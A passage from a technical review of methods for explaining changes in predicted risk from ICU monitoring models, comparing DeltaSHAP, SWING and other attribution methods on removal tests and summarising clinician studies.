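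The area under prediction difference, AUPD, deals with this by averaging the CPD after each removal. In the DeltaSHAP version it is

AUPD = (1/K) × [CPD(1) + CPD(2) + … + CPD(K)]

This gives 0.505 with blood pressure first and 0.329 with heart rate first. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different formula, which averages each CPD with the one before it. With that formula, the same two rankings score 0.368 and 0.191, so AUPD values from the two papers are not comparable. AUPP is the corresponding area for the lowest-ranked values.

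The tests also differ in which values they remove. The *Delta-XAI* tests remove 50 values from anywhere in the record. The DeltaSHAP tests remove only values from the latest hour, and at most a quarter of the features that staff have just measured. If there are eight new vital signs, they remove no more than the top two.

When the DeltaSHAP test removes the lowest-ranked values, it removes as many features as have no new measurement, plus a quarter of the number that do. With 32 features and eight new measurements, it removes 26. DeltaSHAP gives every unmeasured feature exactly zero, so its lowest 26 normally include all 24 forward-filled ones. The test replaces these with their last known values, which they already have, so the prediction doesn't change. An explainer that gives credit to an old lactate result must put more new measurements among its lowest 26, and replacing these can change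 the prediction. This gives DeltaSHAP an advantage in the test regardless of how well it ranks the new measurements.

*Delta-XAI* adds macro versions of the measures. These average each value's attributions over the predictions made while that value is in the look-back window, then rank the averages. For a 48-hour window, the formula covers 95 time steps, about half of them before the value arrives. The macro measures test whether an explainer finds values that matter over a long period, so a high macro score is weak evidence that the explainer can explain one particular jump in risk. Kim and colleagues criticise WinIT for averaging in a similar way.

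The averaging also has to use absolute attributions. A value first gains influence and then loses it while it is in the window, so its signed contributions to successive changes largely cancel. Kim and colleagues convert signed attributions to absolute ones for their tests, but their formula does not show that they do this before averaging.

All these measures use only the ranking. The last addition is the correlation between the size of each attribution and the size of the step when the test removes that value, calculated over the 50 highest-ranked and 50 lowest-ranked values. It can detect an explainer that gets the order right but the proportions wrong. A correlation of 1 is not a realistic target, though, because in a curved model the size of each step depends on which values have already been removed, while each attribution is fixed.

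### What takes the place of a removed value

Each test must also replace the values it removes. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues compared three substitutes, using SWING's attributions and an LSTM on MIMIC-III. They used a generative model's mean squared error to score how far out of distribution the altered records were.

| Substitute | CPD (thousandths) | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|---|
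| Zero | 28.12 | 0.840 |
| Average | 14.85 | 0.222 |
| Last value (forward-filling) | 12.98 | 0.093 |

With identical attributions, replacing values with zeros gives more than twice the CPD of forward-filling. Kim and colleagues conclude that much of the model's reaction to zeros is due to the strange inputs, and they use forward-filling in their other tests. That choice is reasonable, but forward-filling may also lower the CPD by leaving most of the information in place. If a patient's heart rate was 92 an hour ago and is 93 now, replacing 93 with 92 removes little information.

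The choice of substitute can also affect which explainer ranks first. Suppose that in the running example, the score for heart rate rises from 2 at hour 1 to 2.2 at hour 2, and the score for blood pressure rises from 0 to 1. The risk is then 0.900.

| Value removed | Shift with forward-filling | Shift with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, 2.2 | 0.019 | 0.400 |
| Blood pressure, 1 | 0.350 | 0.350 |

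An explainer that compares the patient with the previous hour will rank blood pressure first and score higher on the forward-filling test, while an explainer with a zero baseline will rank heart rate first and score higher on the test that sets removed values to zero. Each test favors the explainer that represents absent values the same way the test does. This is a serious objection to the DeltaSHAP results in particular, because DeltaSHAP forward-fills in the same way as the test.

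Kim and colleagues can reply that the last value is the more natural and realistic reference for explaining a change. Their results also suggest that using the same substitute as the test does not guarantee a method a better score. On the PhysioNet sepsis data, AFO, which draws its replacements from the training data, came second to DeltaSHAP. When they removed parts of SWING, a version with a zero baseline did slightly better than the full method on the highest-ranked values, even though the test used forward-filling.

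A comparison of all the explainers of risk changes under several substitute values is missing. Kim and colleagues tried zeros and averages only with SWING, so we can't tell from their results whether the ranking of methods would change. Jang and colleagues made such a comparison for ordinary predictions. On MIMIC-III, TIMING scored 0.597 and GradSHAP 0.522 with zeros, but both scored 0.250 with averages.

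Forward-filling can also miss inputs that the model responds to. When hour 3 of the running example contains only copies, replacing each copy with the last value before it changes nothing. The test therefore counts the copies as irrelevant, even though the model responds strongly to them. A nurse may want that answer, but it doesn't describe the model's behavior.

### Large swings and missing signs

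CPD adds up the absolute changes in the prediction, so it can grow just because the prediction moves back and forth. For example, if a model's risk is the sigmoid of a sum, and four values contribute 2, 2, −2 and −2 to that sum, the risk is 0.5. Removing positive and negative values alternately, starting with a positive one, moves the risk between 0.5 and 0.119, for a CPD of 1.52. Removing both positive values first lowers the risk to 0.018, where the sigmoid is nearly flat, and the CPD is only 0.96. Neither order is better, because all four values are equally influential.

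Jang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that methods should not use the signs of their attributions to set the order. Ranking strictly by absolute size prevents deliberate manipulation, but a method can still benefit by accident if its ranking alternates between positive and negative attributions. CPP is a partial check, because a method can't lower it by making the prediction swing.

None of these measures tests direction, which is a more important gap. If an explainer reversed every sign, so that the drop in blood pressure appeared to have lowered the risk, its CPD, CPP, areas and correlation would stay the same. Yet direction is one of the main advantages of DeltaSHAP and SWING over FIT. A simple test would check whether removing a value with a positive attribution lowers the explained output. The correlation could also test direction if it used signed attributions and signed steps.

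For now, evidence on whether attributions have the right sign comes mostly from case studies that compare the attributions with medical knowledge. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues show a patient whose sharp drop in systolic blood pressure raises the predicted risk of decompensation, and cite research on the dangers of low blood pressure. In the TIMING paper, Jang and colleagues interpret lower blood pressure as a sign of stability in patients who survived, and cite research on the benefits of treating high blood pressure. Both interpretations can be true, since the patients differ. But if the medical literature can support either sign, agreement with it is weak evidence that the sign is faithful to the model.

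### Testing a change instead of a level

The ICU tests of FIT and WinIT provide little evidence about how well these methods explain changes in risk. The tests typically use one mortality prediction per patient, as Kim and colleagues note in the DeltaSHAP paper. The artificial datasets Spike and State partly fill this gap, because in them an observation counts as correct only if it makes the label change.

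*Delta-XAI* tests explanations on real records by applying CPD and CPP to the difference between two predictions. Removing a value can affect both predictions. Suppose a patient has had high creatinine for days, and it adds 0.20 to the predicted risk at both hours. Removing it lowers each prediction by 0.20 but leaves the difference unchanged, so it contributes nothing to the score. In a test on a single prediction, it would be among the most important values.

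This is the right quantity to test, but most of the test cases involve hardly any change. Kim and colleagues report results separately for hourly changes of at least ten percentage points and for smaller ones. Integrated gradients has a CPD of 281.3 thousandths in the first group, 11.4 in the second, and 13.4 overall. These figures are consistent only if about 0.7% of the cases are in the first group. The same calculation for the other five methods gives 0.6% to 0.8%.

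By this estimate, about 88% of SWING's overall CPD comes from cases in which the risk changed by less than ten points. Staff would rarely ask for most of these changes to be explained. The separate results for large changes are therefore more relevant than the overall average, but they rest on only about 220 cases, if the comparison used all 31,105 predictions that Kim and colleagues sampled.

An average score can also hide differences between sick and stable patients, and with only 2.5% of instances positive, it mostly describes the stable ones. An earlier paper by Baer and colleagues, *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), raised the concern that removal tests give different results for different predicted classes. In hospital data, this could happen because replacing a very sick patient's values with averages makes the patient look healthier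 and changes the predicted risk a lot. The same replacement changes almost nothing for a patient whose values are already average, however good the explanation is.

### Completeness is not faithfulness

It is easy to check completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the change in risk, but attributions can pass this check without explaining anything. For example, two successive predictions that each use a 48-hour window of 32 features draw on 1,568 values in total. Giving each value 1/1,568 of the change would satisfy completeness, and so would giving the whole change to the patient's height.

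Rescaling the scores can add completeness to a method that lacks it. FIT's scores at hour 2 of the running example are 0.545 for heart rate and 0.980 for blood pressure. Multiplying both by 0.401 gives 0.219 and 0.393, which add up to the prediction change of 0.612. The ranking stays the same, so the CPD, the CPP and the areas don't change either. The rescaled numbers look like percentage points of risk, but they still include the delayed effect of hour 1, and they would be positive even if the risk had fallen.

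A method can also score higher without satisfying completeness, as TIMING did against ordinary integrated gradients, which satisfies it. Jang and colleagues accept the loss of completeness in order to see how a value matters in different contexts. In SWING's ablation, the highest CPD likewise came from the version whose attributions no longer add up to the change.

Completeness matters because staff who see "blood pressure +41" on a screen will read the number as a share of the rise, which is wrong unless the entries add up to the whole rise. A total that doesn't match the change can also reveal a calculation error, such as using too few points along the path in integrated gradients. But deciding whether 41 or 34 points better reflects the model's behaviour requires removal tests, and their results depend on what replaces the removed value.

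## Which methods do best, and how far can the rankings be trusted?

In both main comparisons of methods for explaining changes in risk, the researchers' own method came first. DeltaSHAP ranked highest in the paper that introduced it, and SWING ranked highest in *Delta-XAI*. All four DeltaSHAP authors, who list the medical AI company AITRICS as an affiliation, also worked on *Delta-XAI*. One group therefore chose the tests and how to run the competing methods. Both choices affect the rankings, though this doesn't mean the results are wrong.

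### Ranking the newest measurements

*DeltaSHAP* (Kim et al.) compared nine methods on how well they rank the latest hour's measurements, using an LSTM as the monitoring model. AUPD measures how far the prediction moves as the test replaces up to a quarter of these measurements, highest-ranked first, with their last known values. The latest hour's measurements cannot affect the previous hour's prediction, so replacing them shifts the current prediction and the change between the two predictions by the same amount.

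The table gives the AUPD and the average change in the model's AUC, both in ten-thousandths. Higher is better.

| Method | MIMIC-III: AUPD | MIMIC-III: AUC change | PhysioNet 2019: AUPD | PhysioNet 2019: AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaSHAP | 22.59 | 395 | 3.68 | 219 |
| DeepLIFT | 13.95 | 403 | 2.24 | 171 |
| FO | 13.55 | 327 | 2.34 | 195 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.46 | 404 | 2.28 | 176 |
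| AFO | 13.08 | 311 | 3.27 | 208 |
| FIT | 12.60 | 408 | 2.15 | 209 |
| WinIT | 10.06 | 202 | 1.27 | 136 |
| LIME | 8.20 | 274 | 1.13 | 133 |
| GradSHAP | 6.20 | 120 | 0.96 | 104 |

DeltaSHAP's AUPD is 62% higher than DeepLIFT's on MIMIC-III, but only 13% higher than AFO's on the PhysioNet sepsis data. FIT, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all change the AUC slightly more than DeltaSHAP does on MIMIC-III. The shifts in predicted risk are also tiny, probably because most patients are stable and most new measurements barely affect their predictions. DeltaSHAP's AUPD of 22.59 on MIMIC-III is about 0.23 percentage points of risk, compared with 0.14 for DeepLIFT.

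Part of DeltaSHAP's lead may come from the test, which allows only a few removals and removes a value by replacing it with the last known one. If another method ranks an old, forward-filled lactate result first, removing it changes nothing and wastes a removal. DeltaSHAP cannot waste a removal this way because it gives credit only to new measurements. A fairer comparison would have every method rank only new measurements.

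### Ranking every value in the window

In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues adapted 14 existing methods and compared them with SWING. DeltaSHAP is not among the 14, so neither study compares the group's two methods directly. DeltaSHAP would also be poorly suited to the second test, which removes 50 values from anywhere in the record, because it scores at most the 32 features of the newest hour.

The table shows the results for changes from one hour to the next, again with an LSTM. CPD (higher is better) covers the 50 highest-ranked values, and CPP (lower is better) covers the 50 lowest-ranked. Both are in thousandths. The correlation compares the size of each attribution with the effect of removing that value.

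| Method | MIMIC-III: CPD | MIMIC-III: CPP | MIMIC-III: correlation | PhysioNet: CPD | PhysioNet: CPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 | 0.40 | 3.10 | 2.27 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 29.22 | 0.21 | 1.86 | 3.88 |
| TimeX | 16.99 | 50.34 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 5.33 |
| ExtrMask | 16.66 | 29.91 | 0.08 | 1.16 | 4.04 |
| TIMING | 14.99 | 31.22 | 0.19 | 2.73 | 3.12 |
| GradSHAP | 13.73 | 32.97 | 0.14 | 1.60 | 3.48 |
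| DeepLIFT | 13.58 | 35.96 | 0.19 | 2.72 | 3.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.42 | 33.55 | 0.17 | 2.68 | 3.19 |
| AFO | 13.24 | 36.13 | 0.28 | 1.87 | 3.12 |
| FO | 13.14 | 44.02 | 0.26 | 1.17 | 4.63 |
| ContraLSP | 12.88 | 41.62 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 5.32 |
| Dynamask | 11.72 | 53.07 | 0.04 | 1.69 | 4.98 |
| TimeX++ | 11.12 | 34.21 | 0.03 | 1.76 | 3.99 |
| FIT | 3.40 | 35.52 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 3.81 |
| LIME | 2.26 | 32.46 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 3.66 |

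SWING is first in every column and leads on most of the other measures, though not on all the macro measures. These average each value's attributions over many predictions before ranking the values. On MIMIC-III, WinIT has the best macro score for the highest-ranked values (24.87, against 22.27 for SWING), and FIT has the best one for the lowest-ranked values (12.07, against 18.20 for SWING).

Below first place, the order depends heavily on the dataset. Ranked by CPD, TimeX drops from third on MIMIC-III to twelfth on the sepsis data, and WinIT drops from second to sixth. Kim and colleagues conclude that older gradient methods such as integrated gradients typically outperform recent ones. Their conclusion fits the sepsis results better than the MIMIC-III results, since integrated gradients ranks fourth by CPD on the sepsis data but eighth on MIMIC-III.

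### When the lowest-ranked values matter more

On both datasets, every method except SWING has a higher CPP than CPD. Both tests remove 50 values, so removing the values a method ranked least important affected the prediction change more than removing those it ranked most important. For integrated gradients on MIMIC-III, CPP is 2.5 times CPD. A random ranking would score about the same on both tests, so if the numbers are taken literally, 14 published methods did worse than chance.

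A more likely explanation is that the test replaces each removed value with the one before it, while many of the methods compare values with zero or a population average. In the running example, the blood-pressure score recovers from 1 to 0 between hours 2 and 3, and the risk falls by 0.231. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the new score an attribution of zero, so it ranks last. But when the test replaces it with the previous score of 1, the hour-3 risk rises from 0.500 to 0.881, which shifts the prediction change by 0.381. The highest-ranked value is the hour-2 drop in blood pressure, with an attribution of −0.191. Replacing it makes the risk 0.269 at both hours, which shifts the prediction change by only 0.231.

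With the three-hour window used earlier, SWING gives the new reading an attribution of −0.258, its largest, because its baseline contains the previous hour's values, which the test also uses as replacements. SWING's low CPP is therefore partly due to this match between method and test, and the other methods' high CPPs don't show that they misdescribe the model.

Removal tests give more sensible results on Switch-Feature, the artificial dataset in which a hidden state determines which feature matters. Integrated gradients has a CPD of 464 and a CPP of 11 there, and the other five methods tested show a similar gap. SWING, AFO and DeepLIFT nearly tie for first, with CPDs between 525 and 536.

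### Why FIT and WinIT change places

FIT beats WinIT at ranking the newest measurements of MIMIC-III patients, but in the 50-value test WinIT's CPD is almost six times FIT's. WinIT may do better in that test because Kim and colleagues applied it to the difference between two predictions, which the test also measures, but applied FIT to the model itself (*Delta-XAI*, appendix).

Their version of FIT fills in values with its generator and calculates a divergence from the effect on the later prediction. It may therefore give a high score to a value that raises the risk equally at both hours and so has no effect on the change. The adapted WinIT can identify such a value because it uses both predictions.

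The *Delta-XAI* test also uses FIT for something it was not designed to do. FIT scores the measurements within one hour against each other, which suits the *DeltaSHAP* test. *Delta-XAI* ranks FIT's scores from 49 different hours together to select the top 50.

Negative scores may make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues describe FIT and WinIT as giving only the size of each value's influence, but both methods can produce negative scores. If the researchers ranked these scores without taking their absolute values, some influential values would have ended up at the very bottom of the ranking.

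The results show signs of this. In the macro test where FIT did best, most of the movement from removing its lowest-ranked values came from the first few. On the Delayed Spike data, removing WinIT's lowest-ranked values moved the prediction almost as much as removing its highest-ranked ones (398 against 427), and most of that movement again came at the start. The correlation between WinIT's scores and the effects of removal was −0.02. Yet Leung and colleagues had found that the original WinIT almost always ranked the planted spike first.

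No experiment separates these causes. FIT's low score mainly shows that this adaptation of FIT suits this test badly. GradSHAP also shows how much the adaptation matters. It scored less than half as high as integrated gradients in the first study but about the same in the second, where Kim and colleagues gave it a shared baseline for both predictions.

### Other networks, longer gaps and larger changes

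Kim and colleagues repeated the MIMIC-III comparison under other conditions, using SWING and five strong competitors. The table gives CPD in thousandths and has no WinIT result for the 24-hour gap.

| Condition | SWING | WinIT | TIMING | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | AFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 1 hour apart | 23.9 | 19.6 | 15.0 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.2 |
| Convolutional network, 1 hour | 44.0 | 23.2 | 29.8 | 28.7 | 29.6 | 20.6 |
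| Transformer, 1 hour | 25.5 | 17.2 | 22.5 | 16.3 | 15.1 | 14.6 |
| LSTM, 6 hours | 51.5 | 53.0 | 52.8 | 44.2 | 42.0 | 35.2 |
| LSTM, 24 hours | 41.1 | – | 58.8 | 45.8 | 40.5 | 31.0 |
| LSTM, 1 hour, changes of at least 10 points | 397.3 | 341.1 | 285.9 | 281.3 | 296.8 | 279.7 |

SWING also leads on the other two types of network, which is good evidence that its lead does not depend on a quirk of LSTMs. However, the lead does not carry over to longer gaps, which a doctor needs in order to know what has changed since yesterday's visit. At six hours, the CPDs of SWING, WinIT and TIMING are within 3% of each other, and at 24 hours TIMING's is 43% higher than SWING's. SWING still has by far the lowest CPP at both gaps, but its CPP is now higher than its CPD. For the highest-ranked values in hospital data, SWING therefore outperforms existing methods only on hourly changes, although Kim and colleagues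 state in their conference slides that it does so consistently.

SWING's lead also shrinks for large changes, the ones staff would most want explained. Across all hourly changes, its CPD is 78% higher than integrated gradients' and 22% higher than WinIT's. For changes of at least ten percentage points, these figures fall to 41% and 16%.

The published standard errors make most differences look very certain. SWING's 23.87, for example, has a standard error of 0.16 over five runs. But with the look-back window shortened to 24 hours, SWING scored 19.3 with a standard error of 4.6, and WinIT scored 16.8 with a standard error of 3.1. Errors this large make it hard to tell which method is better at that window length, and suggest that the small errors elsewhere may leave out some sources of variation.

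Kim and colleagues also tested the methods on non-hospital data, using recordings of people walking, sitting and falling. SWING had the best score on every measure, although its CPD of 21.8 was barely above DeepLIFT's 21.0. WinIT, which came second on MIMIC-III, had the lowest CPD of the six methods, at 6.6.

### Running times

Both studies measured how many seconds one explanation takes on MIMIC-III.

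| Method | *DeltaSHAP* study | *Delta-XAI* study |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaSHAP | 0.02 | – |
| SWING | – | 0.35 |
| TimeX, TimeX++ | – | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| GradSHAP | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| WinIT | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.22 | 1.31 |
| FO | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| FIT | 0.12 | 1.90 |
| AFO | 39.62 | 1.78 |
| ContraLSP | – | 3.83 |
| ExtrMask | – | 65.33 |

The same method can take very different amounts of time in the two studies. AFO is 22 times faster in the second study, while FIT is 16 times slower. The second study explains a whole window instead of one hour, but that can't account for AFO's speed-up, so the implementations must differ too. Kim and colleagues claim DeltaSHAP is 33% faster than competing methods, based on 0.02 seconds against 0.03. But their ablation lists 0.05 seconds for the same settings, which would make it slower than integrated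 gradients.

SWING takes about four times as long as integrated gradients because it follows several paths. TimeX and TimeX++ take 0.01 seconds to run once their surrogate has been trained.

How a method is programmed can affect its speed more than which method is chosen. Rajkumar and colleagues' data-centre system took 2,626 milliseconds per SWING explanation when it calculated the gradients one at a time and 63 milliseconds when it calculated them in batches. These running times are not a serious obstacle to hourly updates, since even ExtrMask would take only about 22 minutes for a ward of 20 patients.

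### A test by another group

Rajkumar and colleagues' paper shares no authors with the two studies and builds on SWING, so the team had no obvious reason to want SWING to fail. They simulated 48 hours of data-centre measurements, one every ten seconds, and trained a GRU to predict faults from eight temperature-related sensors. They then explained the latest change in the predicted fault probability at 50 moments, each just before a time step labelled as faulty.

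The test replaces the eight highest-ranked values with zero one by one, in both of the windows being compared. Since the researchers had standardised the data, zero is the training average. The score is the average reduction in the size of the prediction change:

score = (1/8) × Σ_k [|Δ| − |Δ_k|]

where Δ is the original change and Δ_k is the change after k replacements. A positive score means that the change got smaller, as one would hope after removing its causes. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from sampled combinations of inputs, and "previous window" stands for integrated gradients along a single straight path from the last window to the current one.

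| Method | Score | 95% interval | SWING minus this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.0261 | −0.010 to 0.068 | −0.042 (−0.082 to −0.008) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.0236 | −0.015 to 0.070 | −0.039 (−0.077 to −0.006) |
| LIME | 0.0106 | −0.015 to 0.045 | −0.026 (−0.058 to −0.001) |
| Integrated gradients, previous window | 0.0061 | −0.041 to 0.053 | −0.022 (−0.064 to 0.018) |
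| SWING | −0.0154 | −0.059 to 0.031 | |

SWING came last, and removing its top values made the changes slightly larger on average. It did worse than three of the four other methods in paired comparisons. However, every method's own interval includes zero, so the test does not clearly show that any of them found the causes of the changes.

This should not be read as a refutation of SWING, because Rajkumar and colleagues used only one trained model and one simulated dataset. Many of the 50 moments belong to the same faults, but they did not account for this when calculating their intervals, nor did they correct for multiple comparisons. Their version of SWING takes its baselines from five steps back instead of one, and they have not checked its output against the original code. Replacing values with zero also favours integrated gradients with a zero baseline, just as forward-filling favours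 SWING in the tests of Kim and colleagues.

The score also lets opposite effects cancel, which CPD was designed to avoid. If one new value adds 0.30 to the risk and another subtracts 0.20, removing them in the correct order gives scores of −0.10 and then +0.10. These average to zero, the same as for two values that the model ignores.

The experiment makes it harder to attribute SWING's success to its construction alone. SWING's advantage disappeared with a different substitute value, measure and kind of data. Rajkumar and colleagues conclude only that their results do not support a claim that SWING is superior.

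### Recomputing explanations only when needed

The main purpose of AdaptiveDeltaXAI, the system that Rajkumar and colleagues built around SWING, is to avoid calculating a new explanation every ten seconds. It keeps a moving average μ of the model's score s, and measures how far each new score departs from it:

r_t = |s_t − μ_(t−1)|

For the temperature data, the system calculates a new explanation if r_t is more than 2.5 times its recent average, if the inputs change unusually fast, or if the displayed explanation is 60 steps old. Otherwise, it shows the last explanation, labelled as old and with fading values.

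On the simulated stream, the system recalculated 8.1% of the time for temperature and 4.6% for power. In a shorter timing test, where it recalculated more often, the average time per step fell from 62.6 to 9.8 milliseconds. On PSM, a public dataset of server measurements, it produced at least one new explanation during 75% of the labelled faults, compared with 53% for recalculation at fixed intervals and 40% at random times, with all three methods producing the same number of explanations. The PSM figures don't measure whether the explanations were correct.

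Such savings matter little for a hospital monitor that updates hourly, and showing old explanations carries a risk. If a patient's condition improves slowly without triggering the rule, the screen could still show the explanation for the earlier rise. The age limit would also need to change, because sixty steps last ten minutes in the data centre but two and a half days on a ward. The scheme makes more sense for bedside monitors that update every few seconds.

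### Three models with a known formula

A different kind of check uses models so simple that anyone can see which inputs they use. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes such an experiment with two successive values of one variable, x_1 and x_2, and three models that forecast the next value:

- Model A: βx_2
- Model B: βx_2 + γx_1
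- Model C: βx_2 + γ(x_2 − δx_1)

For models A and B, x_2 depends on x_1 plus some noise. For model C, x_2 always equals δx_1, so the term in brackets is zero and the model's forecasts match model A's. By the paper's standard, x_1 should receive credit only in model B.

| Method | Credit for x_1 in model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
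| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

FIT, WinIT and Dynamask never report an influence that doesn't exist, so the paper calls them the most promising starting point. But a method that always returned zero would do just as well as FIT and WinIT here. FIT's miss in model B is unsurprising because it scores only the newest values. WinIT's miss is more worrying because it is designed to credit earlier ones. The paper suggests that better generators could help.

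The paper also argues that SHAP must wrongly credit x_1 in model A, whether it replaces absent values with reference values or with plausible ones. The experiment contradicts this for reference values. KernelSHAP correctly gives x_1 zero credit, because model A ignores x_1 and no reference value for x_1 can change the forecast. The argument holds only when the replacement for an absent x_2 depends on x_1.

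Whether crediting x_1 in model C is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. The model would respond if someone changed x_1 alone, but x_1 never changes alone in real data. Forward-filling creates the same situation in hospital records, with δ equal to 1. Suppose a model reacts to the difference between the last two lactate values, and nobody has measured lactate since the previous hour. The latest value is then a copy of the one before, so the difference adds nothing to the risk. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would still give the two values large, opposite attributions from this term. These attributions describe the formula correctly, but a nurse would learn nothing about the patient from them.

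## Does explaining a change in risk help clinicians?

An attribution can be faithful to a model and still mislead the person who reads it. If a model raises a patient's predicted risk because a doctor ordered a test, a faithful attribution points to the order, but staff need to know what is wrong with the patient to treat them. Hardt and colleagues describe several intensive care cases in which the input that raised the prediction differed from the patient's underlying problem.

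### When a correct attribution misleads

Tidal volume is the amount of air that moves in and out of the lungs with each breath. A value of 500 ml is normal, but Hardt and colleagues found that it was associated with a high risk. This is partly because tidal volume is measured only in patients on ventilators, who are sicker to begin with. Even among these patients, though, 500 ml indicated a higher risk. Staff can set a ventilator to a target volume, commonly 500 ml, or to a target pressure, which lets the volume vary more. They choose a target volume more often for serious cases and may switch to pressure as the patient improves.

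A doctor who sees "tidal volume 500 ml: +6 points" could wrongly conclude that the patient's lungs are failing or that a different volume would be safer. Comparing the patient's current values with earlier ones only partly solves this. If the volume has been 500 ml all day, temporal integrated gradients attribute none of the change in risk to it. But if staff have just switched the ventilator from pressure control to volume control and the reading has gone from 430 to 500 ml, the method can attribute a rise in risk to the new reading.

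A model may also learn to raise its predicted risk when norepinephrine appears in the record, because patients in shock receive it, even though the drug lowers their risk of dying. Attributing the increase to norepinephrine would correctly describe the model, but a reader could take it as a reason to stop the infusion. This is confounding by indication, where the reason for giving a treatment makes the treatment look harmful. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of sepsis models, lists this confounding as one reason why feature importance does not establish causes.

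Explanations of changes may be especially prone to this error, because staff often start treatment soon after a patient gets worse. If blood pressure drops at two o'clock and staff start a drug infusion at three, a method that credits only the newest inputs will attribute the three o'clock rise in predicted risk to the drug.

Test orders cause a different misunderstanding. Suppose a worried doctor orders a lactate test, the result is normal, and the model raises the risk because of the order. A nurse who sees "lactate: +8 points" may assume the result was bad. The doctor may take the higher risk as independent support for their suspicion, although the risk rose only because they acted on that suspicion.

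Besides drugs, Hardt and colleagues leave out red cell distribution width, which measures how much red blood cells vary in size. Models often use it, but doctors do not understand its role well. In *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network*, Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2023) report that a Connecticut hospital network's mortality models relied heavily on this measurement. After reviewing the literature, the network's doctors agreed to include it in their own assessments. An unfamiliar measurement can therefore teach doctors something, though nobody tested whether this change improved their judgement.

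When a method's attributions add up to the change in risk, hiding items also leaves part of that change unexplained. If a drug or an order accounts for 9 points of a 20-point rise and the screen leaves it out, the items shown add up to only 11. A separate line such as "treatments and test orders: +9" would preserve the total and show that these points do not come from a test result.

### What clinicians prefer and understand

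A survey of 206 clinicians recruited online, published in 2026, compared three charts that explain a patient's risk of needing a breathing tube within the next hour. A random forest (a collection of decision trees) predicted the risk from six hours of data on ten variables. The charts used SHAP values, which measure how much each variable contributes to a prediction. A force plot shows contributions pushing the prediction up or down, a bar chart shows their importance over time, and a heatmap combines the measurements with their contributions.

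| Chart | Share who preferred it | Correct answers to comprehension questions |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 55% | 76% |
| Force plot | 30% | 92% |
| Bar chart | 15% | 90% |

The most popular chart was also the one clinicians understood least. They saw it only briefly, so practice might help, but preference alone is a poor basis for choosing a display. All three charts include past measurements, but they divide up the current prediction, so they explain the level of risk and not its latest change. The most influential input was the current concentration of inhaled oxygen. Staff raise it when a patient is struggling to breathe, so a clinician could misread it the same way as norepinephrine.

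Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, used a model closer to those in the tests of online explainers. Their LSTM predicts whether a patient on a general ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. They showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic cases, based on real high-risk patients, with three types of explanation:

- Attributions came from integrated gradients.
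- Counterfactuals showed how the patient's measurements would have to differ for the model to stop rating the patient as high-risk.
- Rules listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient in the high-risk group.

Participants rated on a scale from −2 to +2 whether each explanation had increased their trust in the prediction. Attributions averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. Participants also ranked the five features they considered most important, and could revise the ranking after each explanation. They made an average of 0.81 changes after seeing attributions, more than after seeing counterfactuals or rules.

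These effects are modest and don't show that anyone's judgement improved. An expert had confirmed that every case looked high-risk, so the study could not test whether explanations help staff to reject a false alarm. More trust in a prediction is only good if the prediction is accurate. The attributions also explained the level of risk, not the change in it, because the baseline was the median of 100 training records rather than the patient's previous state.

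In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian ICUs. Ten wanted alerts to give them timely information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs. Half wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, another interview study, cardiovascular professionals also asked for a more dynamic view of time series and for normal ranges next to the values. One clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value was.

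Rahman and colleagues also showed their participants alerts with two conflicting explanations. In one case, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while none of the second method's three factors matched it. The participants were not very concerned about the conflict as long as the prediction was accurate, because they would examine the patient anyway. This is reasonable at the bedside, but it means that staff may not notice when an explanation is unfaithful to the model. The predictions were correct in both scenarios, so the interviews provide little evidence about what happens when a convincing explanation accompanies a wrong prediction.

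### Evidence on decisions

In research on sepsis in intensive care, Nagendran and Festor studied that situation by tracking physicians' eyes as they considered safe and unsafe AI advice. The physicians responded differently to the two kinds of advice, but explanations did not stop them from following the unsafe advice. The physicians' reports of how they had used the AI were also unreliable. This weakens the evidence from surveys such as Brown and colleagues', which rely mostly on how participants describe their own trust and understanding.

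Few studies measure what clinicians do in response to explanations. In the review of sepsis models, 64 studies included explanations, but most of these described the model's general behaviour, and few studies examined whether explanations would change decisions or outcomes. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of a sepsis warning system in which 180 nurses and 107 other providers assessed 362 alerts. Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the other providers said that an alert had changed the patient's management. An explanation is unlikely to improve care if clinicians do not act on the alert, although a good explanation might make them more likely to act.

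### What deployed systems show

Several hospitals already show staff that a patient's risk has changed. The three systems below differ in how they do it.

| System | Updated | What it shows about a change | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut network | Every morning | Difference from the previous day | Each feature's contribution to the current risk |
| CoMET | Every 15 minutes | Path of the risk over three hours | Whether the danger is cardiovascular or respiratory |
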